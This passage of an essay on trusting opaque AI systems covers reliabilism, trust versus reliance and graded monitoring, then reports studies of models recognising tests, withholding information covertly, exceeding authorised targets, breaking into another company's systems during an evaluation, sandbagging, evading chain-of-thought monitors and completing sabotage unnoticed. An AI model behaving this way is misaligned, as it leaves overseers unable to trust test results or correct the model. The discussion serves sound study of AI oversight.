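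Accountability is another difference. A manager who turns down good applicants may have to explain himself to his superiors or a court, and could lose his job. Applicants who know this have some reason to expect him to take care. A program faces no such consequences, although the bank that uses it can still be sued.

Programs can also spread the same mistake more widely. Suppose the managers of three banks each refuse 10% of good applicants by mistake, independently of one another. All three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If the banks use the same program, and it makes mistakes at the same rate, all three will refuse one in ten. This seems a good reason to examine the program more closely than any of the managers. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that in two kinds of situation, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency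 than people.

It can also be reasonable to ask for more explanation from machines because more is available. Durán and Pozzi describe a method for measuring how much each piece of information about a person influences a program's output. In their example, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income. This was surprising because he had made $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 report a low income. It looked as if the program might be prejudiced against Vietnamese people, but the analysis showed that his marital status, family relationships and education had mattered most, not his country of origin.

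Nobody could test a bank manager this way, because he can't forget an applicant and then judge her again with one detail changed. The method has limits, since a person's education may depend on where they were born. But it can provide better evidence of what influenced a decision than most people can give about their own decisions.

### Trusting what works

Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if the process is reliable. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It is a version of Alvin Goldman's externalism about justification, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck does not.

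Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also require scientists to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons. Scientists can check that the program solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and that its results match measurements. They can build several different models and see whether they produce the same result. They can look at the past successes and failures of similar programs. Finally, they can ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own because an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

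Durán has since extended the view from simulations to other algorithms. Durán and Pozzi add public argument as a further source of justification, and illustrate it with baricitinib, a drug that an AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. Doctors who read this exchange had better grounds for judging the drug, though they learned nothing from it about how the system worked.

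Examples from medicine seem to strongly support this approach. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and that researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises moods. He argued that doctors should care more about whether an AI system has passed careful tests than about whether anyone can explain it.

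Explanations can even do harm. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The drugs had a clear rationale, since irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death. But in a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

One objection to computational reliabilism is that any test used to show that a program is reliable must itself be shown to be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. But people who insist on transparency have a similar problem. They often explain an opaque program by using a second, simpler program to describe what it does, and then they need a reason to trust the second program's description.

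A more serious objection is that a reliable record may not carry over to new conditions. In a 2015 paper, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The most accurate was a neural network. But a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If hospitals had relied on such a model to decide whom to send home, some of these patients might have died. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same thing.

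More tests on the same records could not have revealed this mistake, because the records supported it. The researchers found it only because they could see how the simpler model worked. So how something works is sometimes the best evidence of whether it will stay reliable.

Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with 95% accuracy. They object that even if the network was reliable, no judge should convict someone because of the shape of his nose. There is also good reason to doubt its reliability. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that it had mainly learned to detect smiles, since the criminals' photographs came from official identity documents and the others from the internet.

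Durán and Pozzi also worry about rare but terrible mistakes. A program that diagnoses cancer and is nearly always right still counts as reliable even if it tells one sick patient that he is healthy. A defender can answer that the required reliability should depend on what people stand to lose, as in Coleman's rule. But then a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Suppose two programs each examine 1,000 scans, 20 of which show cancer. One calls every scan healthy, which makes it useless for finding cancer. The other finds all 20 cancers but also raises 20 false alarms. Both are right 98% of the time.

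Durán and Pozzi's remaining objection, which they call "the tyranny of the few", is that evaluators usually have only a few of the possible signs of reliability and may give those few too much weight. An AI company creates this problem for its customers when it publishes only the three tests its product did best on.

Even when a program is perfectly reliable, its owners may owe people an explanation. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) think that whether an explanation is owed depends on what the program is for. Someone whose mortgage application has failed needs to know why, so that she can improve her chances next time. But a patient may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis that she couldn't follow.

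### Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers deny that believing what an opaque machine produces, even when reasonable, has anything to do with trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) divides accounts of trust into three kinds. *Affective* accounts, such as Baier's, require the trustee to care about the trustor. *Normative* accounts require that the trustor can hold the trustee responsible. AI systems have no emotions, and people can't hold them responsible, so they can't be trusted in either sense. They can be trusted on *rational* accounts, which treat trust as just an estimate of what the trustee will do. But Ryan thinks these accounts describe reliance and not trust, which is also Jones's objection to Gambetta's definition.

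Durán and Pozzi report that Joshua Hatherley reaches a similar conclusion. In his view, relying on someone means predicting what they will do, and trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. An inanimate machine has no obligations to anyone.

Ryan also has the practical worry that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, which is a good reason to be careful with such talk. For example, a hospital that says its diagnostic system "betrayed our trust" is blaming the system, and someone should still ask who chose to buy it.

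Simion and Kelp think that AI can be trustworthy. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and machines get something like obligations from their functions. A thing may have a function because its designer intended it to do something, or because things of its kind have done something useful in the past, which is why they still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood for the second reason, and knives have the function of cutting for both.

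Simion and Kelp describe a cancer-diagnosis program whose designers made it crash whenever it encountered a simple tumour. It works as its designers intended, but it is obviously less trustworthy than a normal program. Their explanation is that programs of this kind exist only because they find tumours, and this function takes priority when it conflicts with the one the designers intended. Their account also makes trustworthiness a matter of degree. A program is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to do what it should, and the more of its tasks this disposition covers.

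In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) prefers to say that we can trust the whole network of people and machines around an AI system if the people are trustworthy and the technology is reliable. Song also objects that if AI could be trustworthy, it would be able to betray us. Replying in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) doubt that this would be so strange. They start from Hawley's point that people can count on something without having a right to it. They argue that if betrayal means failing to do what others have a right to expect, a machine can betray people, because there are things it is supposed to do.

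This makes betrayal very easy. A kettle is supposed to boil water, but if it breaks, its owner may have a grievance against the manufacturer, not against the kettle. Kelp and Simion also point out that people say they trust their own cars and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and they count it against a theory if it treats all such remarks as mistakes. This seems a fairly weak objection, since people also say that their computers hate them, which isn't literally true.

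Their other argument is that some AI systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors, and patients will suffer if nobody trusts these systems. But to benefit, a patient needs only to believe that the system is accurate and act on its results, whether or not philosophers call her attitude trust.

Carter raises a harder problem with YouTube's recommendation system. Its function is to keep people watching, and it might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Simion and Kelp's account seems to imply that it would then be perfectly trustworthy. They reply that it would be trustworthy only *to keep people watching*. This reply is consistent, but it means that a system can be trustworthy in their sense and terrible for its users. A swindler's loyal accountant is also trustworthy in this sense, though not from the victims' point of view.

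Others attribute a little agency to the machine itself. Durán and Pozzi describe how Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI to the Berlin key, which a resident can remove from the door only after locking it. Starke and colleagues count the key as an agent in a minimal sense because it helps make people lock their doors. If a key can be an agent, an AI system certainly can. But nobody trusts a key because of its intentions, so such minimal agency doesn't make AI much more like a babysitter.

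Margit Sutrop, by contrast, thinks that when people speak of trusting AI, they really mean trusting those who develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers often can't foresee what a system will do once it has learned from data. That is true, but we also trust people to handle things they can't foresee, for example by warning us that they can't foresee them. Philip Nickel suggests a middle position, in which a doctor who lets a program decide which patients need intensive care gives it some of her own authority. She can expect the program to work as it should, but its makers are obliged to make it work.

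Nguyen's account avoids most of this dispute, because he thinks people can trust anything they have stopped questioning. A radiologist who no longer wonders whether her program is right trusts it as a climber trusts a rope. This seems the most accurate description of what happens to people who use a good tool every day. The account doesn't require the program to care about anyone, but it also gives her no reason to think her trust is deserved.

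If trust requires goodwill or responsibility, Ryan is right about AI systems as they are usually understood. But if it requires only a settled willingness to depend on something, people clearly do trust AI systems. Either way, the radiologist has to decide how much to check.

### Checking less as confidence grows

In 2020, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed a graded, "incremental" model of trust with three layers. The first and last are the most relevant here. In the first, *simple trust*, someone relies on a system without continuing to monitor it. In the last, *paradigmatic trust*, she also believes that the system is trustworthy.

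Durán and Pozzi illustrate the model with a doctor who starts using a program that recommends treatments. At first she compares its recommendations with her own judgement. After enough good results, she considers it reliable and stops looking for more evidence. She now has simple trust in the program, which is her attitude and not a property of the program. The model doesn't require anyone to attribute feelings or duties to a machine.

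Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into trust. People rely on many things they have never monitored, including their floors. Nguyen would reply that people do trust their floors. But a doctor who never checked the program because she was too busy would also have simple trust in it, which suggests that simple trust is a poor guide to whom or what we *should* trust.

The model would also be more useful if it allowed monitoring to decrease without stopping. Suppose a program reads 2,000 scans a year and normally misreads 2% of them. The doctor rereads 100 at random and investigates if she finds five or more mistakes. If the program is working normally, she has a 5% chance of investigating needlessly. If its error rate has risen to 6%, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, she has a 72% chance of noticing within the year. She avoids 95% of the rereading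 without placing total trust in the program.

### When the trustee may recognise the test

This method works because a program that reads scans doesn't behave differently when a doctor is going to check its answer. A more capable AI system might, and it could then build up a perfect record by behaving well only in tests, like the investment adviser who patiently plans a fraud.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of *covert actions*, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid such actions, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it referred to a test and more common if it didn't.

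The improvement was probably real, but 0.4% may underestimate how often the model would act covertly outside a test. The researchers had also built the situations to provoke covert actions, so neither figure measures how often the model took them in ordinary use.

How much this weakens a test record as evidence depends on how often a model recognises tests. Suppose a model would overstep its limits in half of the situations it didn't recognise as tests, and never in those it did. If it recognised 90% of tests, it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 of them without a lapse, so a clean record would still be strong evidence that a model wasn't of this kind. If it recognised 99%, the chance would be 61%, and a clean record would be much weaker evidence. If it recognised every test, a clean record would be no evidence.

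OpenAI has published a record of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when run without the usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

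This is a large improvement, and ignoring it would be unreasonable. But even 100 runs without a lapse would be compatible with a true lapse rate of up to about 3%, and the result is weaker evidence about situations that don't resemble the test.

A company can also read what a model writes while it works on a problem, which researchers call its *chain of thought*. This doesn't fully remove the opacity, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, just as the shoppers' explanations did. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

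OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

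OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring. They are evidence that Astra can do so, not that it tends to. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

These two results have to be read together, though, because fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors catch 90% of the older model's lapses and 60% of the newer one's. Then 100 flags for the older model would imply about 111 lapses, and 50 flags for the newer one about 83. Lapses would have fallen by only a quarter even though flags halved.

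London's argument about aspirin is therefore harder to apply to systems like Astra. A patient can trust aspirin without knowing how it works, because aspirin doesn't act differently when it is being tested. If a system might detect a test and change its behavior, its test results are weaker evidence of whether it works, and people have a greater need to know how it works. OpenAI similarly concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Unannounced checks during real use would also help, for the same reason that Helen learns more from a statement Mark didn't expect her to read.

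### How far an AI system should trust people

AI systems also have to act on what people tell them, which they usually can't check. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should trust Anthropic most, followed by *operators*, the businesses that build products with Claude, and then users. None of this trust is total. Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. But it should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful an instruction could be, as Coleman's rule would recommend. By default, it should treat a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. It should refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, since people may impersonate the company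 to manipulate it. The constitution is less flexible about oversight. Claude may object to being corrected or shut down by those with legitimate authority over it, but it shouldn't lie or use sabotage to prevent this, even if it is confident that they are wrong. Anthropic's reason is that people can't yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgement are good enough to trust it with that decision.
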